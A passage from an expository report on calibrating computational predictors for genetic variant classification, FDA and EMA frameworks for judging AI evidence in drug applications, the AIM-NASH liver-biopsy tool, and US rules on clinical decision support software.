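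A lower prior means that stronger evidence is needed to reach the same certainty, so the calibration required a likelihood ratio of 33.5 for strong evidence instead of 18.7. A laboratory that uses the calibrated scores with the 2018 weights therefore has some margin for error.

| Program | Supporting | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEL | 0.644 to 0.773 | 0.773 to 0.932 | 0.932 or more |
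| BayesDel | 0.13 to 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.50 | 0.50 or more |
| MutPred2 | 0.737 to 0.829 | 0.829 to 0.932 | 0.932 or more |
| VEST4 | 0.764 to 0.861 | 0.861 to 0.965 | 0.965 or more |
| CADD | 25.3 to 28.1 | 28.1 or more | Not reached |
| PolyPhen-2 | 0.978 to 0.999 | 0.999 or more | Not reached |

Genetics laboratories treat a high score from a prediction program as evidence that a variant causes disease and a low score as evidence that it is benign. They don't count scores in between as evidence either way.

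The calibration also showed that some laboratories had been misinterpreting scores from popular programs. CADD's developers had recommended 20 as the cut-off for a damaging variant, but a score of 20 was about six times as likely for a benign variant as for a pathogenic one, which made it moderate evidence that the variant was benign. The cut-off also flagged 65% of the rare variants in gnomAD, a large population database, although only about 4% of gnomAD's rare variants should be pathogenic. Some laboratories had required CADD, SIFT and PolyPhen-2 to agree, but even when all three scores were at their developers' cut-offs, the combination did not reach the "supporting" level of evidence.

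Pejaver and colleagues then tested their thresholds on 9,114 variants added to ClinVar during the following year. In the range for strong evidence, every program that had reached that level again exceeded the required likelihood ratio. In the range for moderate evidence, only PhyloP fell slightly short.

### What a prediction can now decide

When a computer prediction counts as strong rather than supporting evidence, adding one other piece of evidence can be enough to classify a variant as likely pathogenic. For example, under the weights in the 2015 rules, a variant with a REVEL score of 0.95 that is absent from population databases reaches a 90% probability of being pathogenic. It is then classified as likely pathogenic, even though nobody has tested the protein or studied the patient's family.

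Some geneticists worried that the new thresholds would give too many variants a strong result. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* reports a median of one such variant per person, with a range of zero to four, in the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases. An expert could examine that few individually, but the count doesn't show how many of them cause disease.

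Computer predictions can do more to support classifying a variant as benign than as pathogenic. Under the 2015 rules, two supporting pieces of benign evidence are enough for "likely benign", and one moderate piece is worth two supporting ones. Pejaver and colleagues therefore accept, as an interim solution, that a laboratory may call a variant likely benign when a moderate computer prediction is the only evidence. However, they also warn in their introduction that predictors alone can't classify a variant, and Richards and colleagues advised against relying on predictions alone.

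The arithmetic supports this exception. If a variant starts with a 10% probability of being pathogenic, moderate benign evidence lowers that probability to 2.5%. But if laboratories dismissed 1,000 variants at exactly that level, about 25 would be pathogenic, and some patients would miss a diagnosis.

People still interpret the results when a program's predictions have a fixed weight. Richards and colleagues strongly recommend that a board-certified specialist do this, and the rules allow professional judgement about the strength of each piece of evidence. The fixed weight usefully limits that judgement, because a specialist who finds a prediction persuasive still can't count it for more than its measured value.

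### AlphaMissense and other newer models

AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, applies methods from protein-structure prediction to missense variants. Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, calibrated it along with VARITY and ESM1b, a language model trained on protein sequences. Pejaver, in *Expanding and automating the calibration of computational tools for clinical variant classification*, reports that all three could provide strong evidence that a variant causes disease and moderate evidence that it is benign, though sometimes for few variants. Compared with the four programs that ClinGen already recommended, they offered at best a modest improvement in the trade-off between strong evidence and false alarms. The newer models therefore carry about the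 same weight as REVEL.

AlphaMissense and older programs often disagree about individual variants. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* reports 2,180 variants of uncertain significance for which existing tools gave evidence of disease. AlphaMissense rated 1,643 of them pathogenic, 337 benign and 200 ambiguous. If a laboratory could choose a program after seeing the scores, it could get evidence for or against disease for those 337 variants. Pejaver and colleagues therefore tell laboratories to choose one program before seeing any scores, and to use it for all genes unless experts have set a different standard for a particular gene.

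Researchers have begun to use language models in the same framework. *OtoVCE* describes a system for variants linked to hereditary hearing loss that converts the evidence strengths assigned by a language model into the standard likelihood ratios. It skips the language model when fixed rules have already put the probability at 99% or above, or at 10% or below. Using a factor of 18.7 for evidence the model labels "strong" is justified only if tests on variants of known effect show that its "strong" labels are that informative.

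### Counting the same evidence twice

Laboratories can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and computer predictions often overlap with other evidence. For example, the 2015 rules give moderate weight to a variant's position in a critical part of a protein, such as the active site of an enzyme. If a program gave that variant a high score, it probably did so partly because of the position. A laboratory that counts the score as strong evidence and the position as moderate evidence would calculate a 90% probability that the variant is pathogenic and classify it as likely pathogenic, largely because it counted the position twice.

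Pejaver and colleagues cap the combined weight of the two kinds of evidence at "strong", which leaves this variant at 68% and classified as uncertain. They see a similar risk when another variant at the same position is known to cause disease, but their cap doesn't cover that case. They also recommend programs that don't use population frequency directly, so that laboratories can count a variant's frequency as separate evidence.

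A program tested on variants from its own training set may have memorised the answers, so Pejaver and colleagues removed those variants. For programs such as REVEL that combine the scores of other programs, they also removed the other programs' training variants where these were available. Removing individual variants doesn't fully prevent inflated scores, because a program can learn that most known variants in a gene are pathogenic and then score well on new variants in that gene without distinguishing harmful from harmless ones.

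The ClinVar classifications may also depend on the programs. If a laboratory used REVEL to help classify a variant as pathogenic, then using that classification to test REVEL is partly circular. The 9,114 later variants have the same problem, since laboratories were already using such programs when they classified them. Pejaver and colleagues want ClinVar to record which program, version and score contributed to each classification, so that researchers can exclude the affected variants. Laboratory measurements of protein function would be a more independent test, provided nobody had used them to train the program.

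### Differences between genes and ancestries

One set of thresholds for all genes can be badly wrong for some of them. Chen and colleagues compared ClinGen's thresholds with thresholds fitted to individual genes. In *MSH2*, a gene linked to inherited bowel cancer, REVEL's standard thresholds gave evidence in the right direction for 53% of the variants of known effect, compared with 93% for the gene's own thresholds. Across 101 genes, the gene-specific thresholds for REVEL matched the expected likelihood ratios at least as well in 75. For AlphaMissense they did so in 64 of 98 genes, a difference that could be due to chance. These comparisons also favor the gene-specific thresholds to the extent that the same variants were used to set and test them.

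*ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* provides a gene-specific weight for predictions about *BRCA1*, a breast and ovarian cancer gene. It found that an AlphaMissense score of 0.75 or more multiplied the odds of disease by about 7, which is moderate evidence. Only 5% of the variants had scores too close to the middle to be informative. Because the researchers chose the cut-offs to get strong evidence for as many variants as possible, the factor may be smaller for new variants.

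The share of missense variants that cause disease also varies by gene. Chen and colleagues estimated this share for 648 genes and found values from nearly 0% to 32%, with a median of 5%. If laboratories apply the 2018 weights to every gene, the same evidence leads to very different probabilities that a variant causes disease, depending on the gene.

| Prior probability | After strong evidence | After strong and moderate evidence |
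|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 45% |
| 5% (median gene) | 50% | 81% |
| 10% (standard assumption) | 68% | 90% |
| 32% (highest gene) | 90% | 97% |

In the median gene, a variant classified as likely pathogenic under the rules would have an 81% chance of causing disease. This figure is probably too low for patients with symptoms, because Chen and colleagues estimated the share of variants in the general population that are harmful, and a patient whose illness fits the gene is more likely to carry a harmful one. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* uses a prior probability of 10% for diagnosing such a patient and 1% for screening people for unrelated findings. A score that is nearly enough for a diagnosis can therefore be weak evidence in a healthy person, so a weight needs a stated context of use.

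Most genes have too few known variants to be calibrated separately. Chen and colleagues calibrated 132 genes separately, about 3% of those linked to disease. For another 2,637 genes, they pooled sections of proteins in which a program's scores had a similar distribution. This gave evidence for 74% of variants in the typical gene, compared with 68% under the standard thresholds. Pooling relies on the assumption that sections with similar score distributions have similar proportions of harmful variants at each score.

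Ancestry may cause errors that thresholds for individual genes wouldn't fix. Genetic databases contain more people of European ancestry than of any other, so a harmless variant that is fairly common in a poorly sampled population can appear to be absent. Under the 2015 rules, that absence counts as moderate evidence that the variant causes disease, and with a supporting prediction it would raise the probability that it does from 10% to 50%. The laboratory would still classify the variant as uncertain, but would have ruled out an equally common variant in a well-sampled population. Pejaver and colleagues give a single set of thresholds for everyone, so a laboratory can't tell from their tables whether a score of 0.932 is equally informative in people of different ancestries.

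### The revised standard

The ACMG/AMP working group asked other specialists about its draft in 2013, and most favoured a points system. The group decided against one because exact points would have implied more knowledge about each type of evidence than anyone had. After the 2018 analysis, *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines*, by Tavtigian, Boucher and Biesecker, converted the likelihood ratios into points. Supporting evidence is worth 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8, and evidence that a variant is benign is worth negative points. Each point multiplies the odds by 2.08, so 6 points multiply them by 81, the factor needed for "likely pathogenic".

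The next version of the standard (SVC v4.0) uses points and adds flow diagrams to guide curators, the people who classify variants. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which more than 40 curators from 25 institutions used a draft to classify 20 variants. All the curators agreed on 14 of the variants when the classes were grouped into pathogenic, uncertain and benign, and on 8 when the uncertain class was split into three.

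Everyone in the pilot received the same evidence, so agreement would probably be lower in practice, where laboratories have to find their own. Agreement also doesn't show that a classification is correct. The curators classified one variant as "likely benign" by following the draft, but 8 of 19 thought the only evidence, the variant's frequency in the population, didn't justify that classification.

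Biesecker and colleagues planned to add ten variants, revise the draft where necessary and run a final pilot with more than 100 participants. ClinGen was still updating the pilot's online calculator in late July 2026 (*All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News*, 2026) and labels it as not intended for clinical use. Until the new standard is final, laboratories can use the 2015 rules and ClinGen's later recommendations.

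## How regulators judge AI evidence in drug applications

A genetics laboratory can give a program's score a fixed weight because the program does the same job every time, but AI models in drug applications do many different jobs. They might predict how the body clears a drug, sort reports of side effects or pick settings for a factory. The FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Henderson adds in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that these submissions were concentrated in cancer and neurology.

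The FDA has proposed a procedure for working out how much evidence each of these uses needs, because no single accuracy threshold would suit them all. The procedure appears in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that develop or make drugs (sponsors). The guidance isn't binding, and a sponsor can take another approach that satisfies the law. Its central term is credibility, meaning trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, based on evidence the sponsor has collected.

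### The seven steps

1. Define the question of interest, which is the specific question or decision that the model addresses.
2. Define the model's context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

A context of use defines the model's role and scope. The role is what the model produces and how people will use the output. The scope is how much the answer depends on the model, so the sponsor has to state what other evidence, such as animal or clinical studies, will help answer the question.

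Model risk combines model influence and decision consequence, which the FDA rates separately. Influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Consequence is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision would be, based on its severity and probability, and does not depend on how the sponsor uses the model. A sponsor can therefore lower a model's influence by adding other evidence, but this does not make a wrong decision less serious.

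The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials all participants stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. Some of them were found to be at low risk. The sponsor now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants from their baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that it can send them home. Drug B is an injection sold in multidose vials, and its manufacturer wants to use an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images.

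| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which participants don't need to stay in hospital? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Other evidence | None | Measurements of sample vials from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High, because someone could have the reaction at home | High, because a wrong volume could cause medication errors |
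| Model risk | High | Medium |

Model risk is separate from the quality of the software. Even an excellent model for Drug A would be high-risk, and the sponsor would have to provide more evidence for it than for a mediocre model with little influence.

Some invented numbers, not the FDA's, show why the context of use matters when a sponsor plans its tests. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction to Drug A. A model that classed everyone as safe to go home would be right about 950 people, so its accuracy would be 95%, but it would miss all 50 reactions. A second model might class 400 people as needing to stay in hospital, including 48 of the 50. It would be right about only 646 people, or 65%, but it would miss only two reactions. The first model has the higher overall accuracy, but the second is better for this use, so the sponsor needs to measure the share of reactions that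 a model misses.

The test data also needs to include enough reactions to measure the share that the model catches. If a model caught all 50 reactions in its test data, it might still miss about 6% of reactions in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. Many drugs with a rare, dangerous side effect cause fewer than 50 cases of it in trials.

### What the sponsor has to show

In the fourth step, which is the most detailed part of the guidance, the sponsor describes the model, its data and how it was trained, with more detail for riskier uses. The data should be accurate, complete, traceable and relevant to the context of use. The test data should be independent of the development data, for example because they come from a different trial or health system. The sponsor should give a confidence interval with every performance figure.

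If a person will use the model's output, the FDA wants sponsors to test the person and the model together. This is one of the most useful recommendations in the draft because, as the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues showed, a reviewer won't necessarily improve on the model's accuracy.

The sponsor then carries out the plan and writes a credibility assessment report. It submits the report or keeps it ready for an inspection, depending on what it has agreed with the FDA.

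If the model is not credible enough for its risk, the sponsor has five options. It can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test the model more rigorously or develop it with more data, add controls that limit the harm from errors, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the context of use. For Drug A, the sponsor might let people go home only if a blood test six hours after the dose is normal. If that test can detect the reaction early, the model's influence falls, and its risk might fall from high to medium. Alternatively, a nurse could check on people at home, which leaves the model's influence unchanged but makes an error less likely to kill someone.

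A model can also become less accurate after it passes its credibility assessment, because the data it receives may come to differ from its training data. This matters most in factories, where a model may run for years. The FDA advises manufacturers to monitor performance, decide in advance what would trigger a new test, and repeat parts of the assessment after a significant change.

### When a discovery output becomes evidence

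The FDA's draft doesn't cover drug discovery. It also excludes office tasks, such as drafting an application, that don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies. pharmaphorum's *Regulating the invisible hand* explains that discovery comes well before any regulatory decision. EFPIA, a European trade association for drug companies, quotes a similar reason from a draft by the European Medicines Agency (EMA): AI in discovery can have a low regulatory impact if poor performance harms only the developer. If a model's wrong prediction leads a company to make a useless molecule, the company wastes its own money, and later tests will usually expose the mistake.

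Under the draft, then, Insilico Medicine would not need to establish the credibility of the ranking that led it to rentosertib's target.

The guidance covers a model's output when it is used to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Suppose software ranks 500 molecules by their predicted toxicity to the heart, and chemists make the ten that look safest. This use is part of discovery and falls outside the guidance. If the company cites the same prediction two years later as a reason to do fewer animal studies, the prediction becomes evidence and the guidance applies. The FDA lists reducing animal studies of toxicity among its examples of such uses. The company may then need records of training data and software versions that its discovery team never kept. Henderson therefore advises teams to keep these records for any model whose output might end up in an application.

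The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the draft does not require companies to disclose how many candidates their software proposed or how many of those failed. These numbers would help reviewers judge a positive result, especially when only one trial supports the drug.

The EMA's reflection paper on AI covers every step "from drug discovery to the post-authorisation setting" (EMA, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle*). *EMA adopts reflection paper on AI/ML in drug development* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that the agency adopted it in September 2024, after many respondents had asked for more information about its scope. Under the 2023 draft, a company that submits discovery results as part of its evidence should follow the principles for nonclinical development, the stage of laboratory and animal testing (Mondaq, *EMA publishes first draft of reflection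 paper on the use of AI*).

The FDA and the EMA differ less than their stated scopes suggest, because both are concerned with AI output from drug discovery once it supports a regulatory decision. The EMA's draft addressed this case directly, while sponsors have to infer it from the scope of the FDA's guidance. EFPIA accepts the EMA's broad scope but wants regulators to exempt any use that affects neither the benefit-risk balance nor a regulatory decision.

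The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, also exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development (Article 2(6)). A hypothesis generator that only researchers use would normally qualify, but one also marketed for diagnosing patients would not. The exemption doesn't change medicines law, so research results in a drug application still have to meet the EMA's standards. Sommer and Chatzidimitriadou (2024), in *European Regulator Clarifies Guidance on the Use of AI*, say that the Act regulates only a small subset of the AI systems in the life sciences, and that the EMA's paper addresses this gap.

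In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA published ten joint principles for AI in drug development. Most of them, such as a clear context of use and a risk-based approach, repeat ideas from the FDA's draft. The principles add agreement between the two agencies and a broader scope than the draft. According to Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026), they apply to evidence from early research onwards, though following them is voluntary.

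### Computer models in place of animal tests

Regulators use the term "new approach methodologies" (NAMs) for alternatives to animal tests, such as human cells on a chip or computer models. NAMs include AI software that predicts toxicity. Predicting toxicity is probably the easiest way for a discovery tool's output to become evidence in a drug application.

In March 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on validating NAMs. The National Law Review summarises its four considerations:

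- **Context of use:** which decision in drug development the method supports.
- **Human biological relevance:** whether the method represents the human biology that matters for that decision.
- **Technical characterisation:** whether the method is reliable and reproducible.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it performs well enough for its regulatory role.

The FDA doesn't always require formal validation. A method that is fit for purpose may address a specific concern about toxicity as one part of the total evidence, but the company still has to show that the method can answer the question. A model might help to show that a drug doesn't block a particular channel in heart cells, especially if a laboratory test gives the same result. The same model couldn't show whether the liver converts a drug into something that damages the kidneys. The FDA notes that animal studies may remain important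 for toxicity that arises from interactions between organs.

A second document, published on 22 September 2026, replaces many references to "animal" studies in the FDA's regulations with "nonclinical" studies. It defines these to include computer modelling, cell-based tests, organ chips and animal studies. The FDA says the change imposes no new testing requirements and mainly removes wording that could imply only animal tests are acceptable. An AI prediction would therefore belong to a recognised category of evidence, but the company would still have to show that the prediction was credible.

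The FDA issued this as a direct final rule, a procedure agencies use for changes they expect to be uncontroversial. The rule takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless the FDA receives significant adverse comments and withdraws it. The comment period runs until 7 December 2026, so as of 4 December it was not certain that the rule would take effect.

A method accepted in one application isn't automatically accepted in the next. The FDA keeps a database of cases in which its reviewers have considered new approach methodologies (NAMs), and according to the National Law Review, the agency warns that a method's inclusion is not general approval. The developer of a method that many companies want to use can instead apply for qualification, a regulator's formal acceptance of a method for one stated context of use.

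### An AI reader of liver biopsies

AIM-NASH, an AI tool from PathAI, scores biopsies in trials of drugs for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. It was the first AI-based method to receive a qualification opinion from the EMA, and the FDA qualified it in December 2025.

A pathologist in such a trial examines stained slices of liver and gives four scores: fat from 0 to 3, inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooning (swelling of damaged liver cells) from 0 to 2, and scarring (fibrosis) from 0 to 4. Researchers use these scores to help decide who can join the trial and whether the drug has worked. Expert pathologists often disagree about the scores, and the same pathologist may score a slide differently the second time.

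The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) reports agreement between pathologists as weighted kappa. With the linear weights that PathAI used, the formula is:

kappa = 1 − (average difference between two readers' scores ÷ average difference expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two pathologists differ by 0.4 points on average and chance alone would produce a difference of 0.8, kappa is 0.5. Agreement between pathologists is substantial for fat and fibrosis but only poor to moderate for inflammation and ballooning, and training programmes haven't solved the problem.

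Disagreement on this scale can hide a drug's benefit. Suppose 40% of patients on a drug truly improve, compared with 20% on placebo, but readers misjudge one in five of the patients who improved and one in five of those who did not. The trial would then record improvement in 44% of patients on the drug and 32% on placebo. The difference would shrink from 20 percentage points to 12, and the trial would need about three times as many patients to detect it reliably.

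PathAI trained one set of neural networks to label every pixel of a digitised slide, using 116,346 annotations from 76 pathologists. It trained a second set to turn the pattern of labels into scores, using scores from ten pathologists. During training, the second set also estimated how far each of the ten tended to score high or low, and it leaves out these tendencies when it scores a new slide. This removes differences between the ten pathologists but not a tendency that all of them share.

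### How PathAI validated the tool

PathAI first checked the software on slides from one trial not used in training: 639 stained to show fat, inflammation and ballooning, and 633 stained to show fibrosis. It then used a second test set from two further trials, with 1,430 and 1,432 slides. These three trials mostly studied types of drug that were absent from the training data, though one included an ASK1 inhibitor, a type also tested in the training trials. The software met criteria that PathAI had set in advance, and the company then locked it so that it would no longer change.

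Further studies tested the locked software alone, the coloured overlays that show pathologists what it has detected, and finally pathologists using the software as they would in a trial. The FDA recommends this last kind of test for a model that works with a person.

For most of these studies, PathAI took its reference score from a panel of two pathologists, with a third to settle disagreements. It then compared how closely the tool and individual pathologists working without it each agreed with the panel. "Non-inferior" means that the tool's agreement was no more than a preset margin below that of the individual pathologists.

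| Feature | Agreement between pathologists | Tool compared with individual pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Fat | Substantial | Non-inferior |
| Fibrosis | Substantial | Non-inferior |
| Inflammation | Poor to moderate | Superior |
| Ballooning | Poor to moderate | Superior |

The tool helped most where pathologists disagree most, as PathAI had hoped. But these comparisons can't show that the tool is more accurate than a panel, because the panel's answers were treated as correct. Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool* reports that the EMA committee concluded AIM-NASH varies less than the usual consensus of three pathologists. This conclusion is about consistency, and locked software should give an identical image the same score every time, whether or not the score is right.

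The EMA also considered published studies in which researchers used the tool to rescore completed trials. It concluded that rescoring made the difference between drug and placebo clearer without introducing bias. This is useful evidence, but a clearer difference does not by itself prove that the scores are more accurate.

Only 57 of 6,227 training slides came from livers scored as having no inflammation, and only 222 of 6,215 from livers with no fibrosis. The EMA asked whether the software had been trained on enough of these slides. This matters because an effective drug should produce more such livers. PathAI replied that it had used slides with rare scores more often during training, and it promised to collect extra cases and monitor performance on them. The EMA accepted this. It also noted that all the validation data came from the United States, and recommended including pathologists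 from other regions in any later studies.

### What the pathologist still decides

The EMA did not accept AIM-NASH as a reader of liver biopsies in general. It agreed to a narrow context of use:

| Element | What the EMA accepted |
|---|---|
| Setting | Phase 2 and phase 3 trials in MASH |
| Output | Scores for fat, inflammation, ballooning and fibrosis |
| Purpose | Choosing patients, and measuring primary or secondary outcomes based on biopsies |
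| User | A single central pathologist, whom the tool assists |
| Pathologist's part | Confirm that the sample is usable, look for other findings, and accept or reject each score |
| Equipment | The Aperio AT2 slide scanner |

PathAI earlier described the tool as an adjunct that "aids the pathologist", according to its reply to the EMA's first questions. The EMA asked the company to justify this description and later suggested wording that specifies what the pathologist must do, which PathAI accepted. The change matters because "aids" could describe almost any arrangement, including one in which the pathologist barely looks at the slide.

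The detailed workflow gives the pathologist less freedom than the context of use suggests. If the pathologist's own score is within one point of the tool's, the pathologist accepts the tool's score. If the scores differ by two points, the slide goes to a second pathologist. In the rare case that the two pathologists can't agree, the first pathologist's score is final. Pathologists can also reject a slide because of its quality or signs of another disease.

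Ballooning is scored only from 0 to 2, so when the tool gives a 1, no possible score is two points away. Under this rule, the pathologist can't reject that 1 for disagreement alone, even if convinced that the liver has no ballooning. One point can also decide a result, since MASH trials often count a fall of one fibrosis stage as an improvement. AIM-NASH therefore works as decision support when the disagreement is large, but its score is close to final when the disagreement is small.

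A good argument for the rule is that one-point disagreements between pathologists make up much of the inconsistency the tool is meant to reduce, and letting pathologists adjust every score by a point would bring it back. The validation results support this argument more strongly for inflammation and ballooning, where the tool did better than individual pathologists, than for fat and fibrosis, where it was only non-inferior.

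The EMA worried that the software might in effect score most slides in a trial while people scored only the rejected ones. So far, pathologists have rejected a negligible number. They may nearly always agree with the tool, but automation bias would also lead to few rejections, and the one-point rule makes rejections rare anyway. The EMA advises drug developers to check whether a drug's effect changes when they use the tool's scores instead of human scores for the rejected slides. This would be a modest check if it involved only a few slides. Developers would learn much more by having pathologists score a random sample without seeing the tool's output.

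The decision consequence for such a tool would surely be high on the FDA's scale, because wrong scores could make an ineffective drug look effective. The tool's influence is harder to rate, because the pathologist's review lowers it in principle, but how much depends on how often a pathologist would overrule the software.

The EMA's opinion covers only the locked version of the tool. PathAI sought advice in 2021, applied for qualification in June 2023 and received the committee's agreement in February 2025. A major change, such as a substantial amount of new training data, might require another qualification. The EMA has no procedure for updating a qualification, so a drug company that uses a version with minor changes has to document them in its own marketing application. These limits protect trials from untested changes but also discourage PathAI from improving the tool.

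### Objections to the FDA's framework

The drug industry has generally reacted mildly to the draft. Nikhil Pradhan, a lawyer at Foley & Lardner, told pharmaphorum that the extra information is no more onerous than what companies might have to provide for conventional methods. His main concern is trade secrets, since a company that once treated its model as a black box may have to explain it to the FDA, and might therefore put more effort into patents. But federal law generally bars the FDA from publishing trade secrets, so explaining a model to the agency doesn't necessarily reveal it to competitors. The draft also asks for less detail for lower-risk uses.

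Updating a model is a more serious problem. Makers of AI-based medical devices can agree on a "predetermined change control plan" with the FDA, which lets them make specified changes later without a new submission. Henderson points out that no such plan exists for models used in drug development. The draft partly addresses this for manufacturing by letting a company propose in its marketing application how it will manage changes to a model, and agree in advance which changes it can make without submitting them first. That doesn't help the developer of a tool like AIM-NASH, whose software supports trials of many companies' drugs.

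The framework also sets no numerical thresholds. A sponsor can follow all seven steps without learning how many missed reactions would be acceptable for Drug A. Genetics laboratories, by contrast, know what likelihood ratio a score must reach to count as strong evidence. The FDA's position, in effect, is that the right criteria depend on the use, and it strongly encourages sponsors to discuss them with the agency early. That's fair, since no single threshold could apply to both a fill-level camera and a model used to decide which patients can go home. But because these discussions are private, other sponsors don't learn what the agency accepted, and two review teams could set different standards for similar models. Publishing anonymised examples with the agreed criteria would help.

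RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics want similar clarity about the FDA's proposed pilot of AI in early trials, including specific metrics, goals and a governance structure. They also suggested that the agency consider aligning its thinking with other regulators. The FDA has made some progress on this through its joint principles with the EMA.

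The draft is still not final. Its comment period closed in April 2025, the FDA's website still called it a draft in June 2026, and the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among the drug guidances issued between January and 20 October 2026. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July the FDA's drug centre added guidance on software assurance for AI in manufacturing and clinical investigations to its plans for the year.

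Staff changes may have slowed the work. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that the commissioner, Marty Makary, who had promoted AI tools inside the agency, and the chief AI officer have both left. Tala Fakhouri, listed in the draft guidance as the drug centre's contact, has also left, and told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads and governs the FDA's agency-wide work on AI. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority. In November 2026 the FDA (2026) again called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority but gave no date for the final guidance.

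## When clinical software counts as decision support in US law

The FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug applications covers evidence that companies submit to the agency, while the law on medical devices applies to software that advises a doctor about a patient. If the software is a device, the FDA can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective, often before it goes on sale. The FDA doesn't check the quality of advice from software that isn't a device.

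In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the main US law on drugs and devices. Under this section, software that helps health professionals make decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets these criteria.

The exclusion covers less than people usually mean by decision support. A program that analyzes electrocardiograms for a cardiologist is a device because of the data it uses, even if the cardiologist makes every diagnosis.

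### The four criteria

| Criterion | What the law requires of the software | Example that fails, according to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body | A program that looks for an abnormal rhythm in a heart trace |
| 2. Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines | A program that suggests a diagnosis from sources nobody can verify |
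| 3. Recommendations | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | An insulin-dose calculator for people with diabetes |
| 4. Independent review | It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them | A ranked list of depression treatments without the full studies behind it |

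Software has to meet all four, so failing one is enough to make it a device.

Whether software meets the inputs criterion depends on the form of the data. Non-device software may use a radiologist's written finding but not the scan itself. One blood-pressure reading counts as medical information, while glucose readings from a continuous monitor count as a pattern. The FDA also treats a sequencing machine's list of a patient's DNA variants as a pattern, so software that analyses the list and recommends treatments is a device. But non-device software can list approved drugs after a doctor enters the result of an FDA-authorised test for mutations in *EGFR*, a gene involved in lung cancer.

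Under the recommendations criterion, the FDA accepts a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not a specific instruction or an output meant to replace the professional's judgement.

Congress also allowed the health secretary to bring an excluded type of software back under device law, after a public comment period, by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

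### What a doctor must be able to review

To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs as input
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they relied on
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the record

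In two of the FDA's examples, the second half of that list determines whether a program is a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is not a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies, so it is a device.

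Another example is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but they don't tell doctors which parts of the record it uses, how independent the test data were or which variables influenced the recommendation. The FDA therefore classes it as a device, regardless of how well it performs.

The criterion therefore tests whether a doctor can inspect a recommendation, not whether it is right. A very accurate program that nobody can explain is a device, while a less accurate one can avoid regulation if it uses accepted sources and shows its reasoning. This division makes sense only if doctors who can see the reasoning usually notice when it is wrong.

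Large language models make the criterion harder to apply. A model can write a fluent rationale for any recommendation, but the rationale may not describe how the model reached that recommendation. Checking the studies it cites is useful, but doesn't show a doctor why the model left out others.

### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 version

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency didn't ask for public comment first. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA reissued the new guidance on 29 January with a small correction about urgent decisions.

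| Issue | 2022 guidance | Guidance of 29 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Device | Still fails the recommendations criterion, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Device | The FDA won't enforce device rules in several examples |
| Urgent decisions | Device, under the recommendations criterion | Device, mainly under the independent-review criterion |
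| Explaining the algorithm | Detailed disclosure | A summary suited to the user, with the most relevant information first |
| Software for patients or caregivers | Device | Device |

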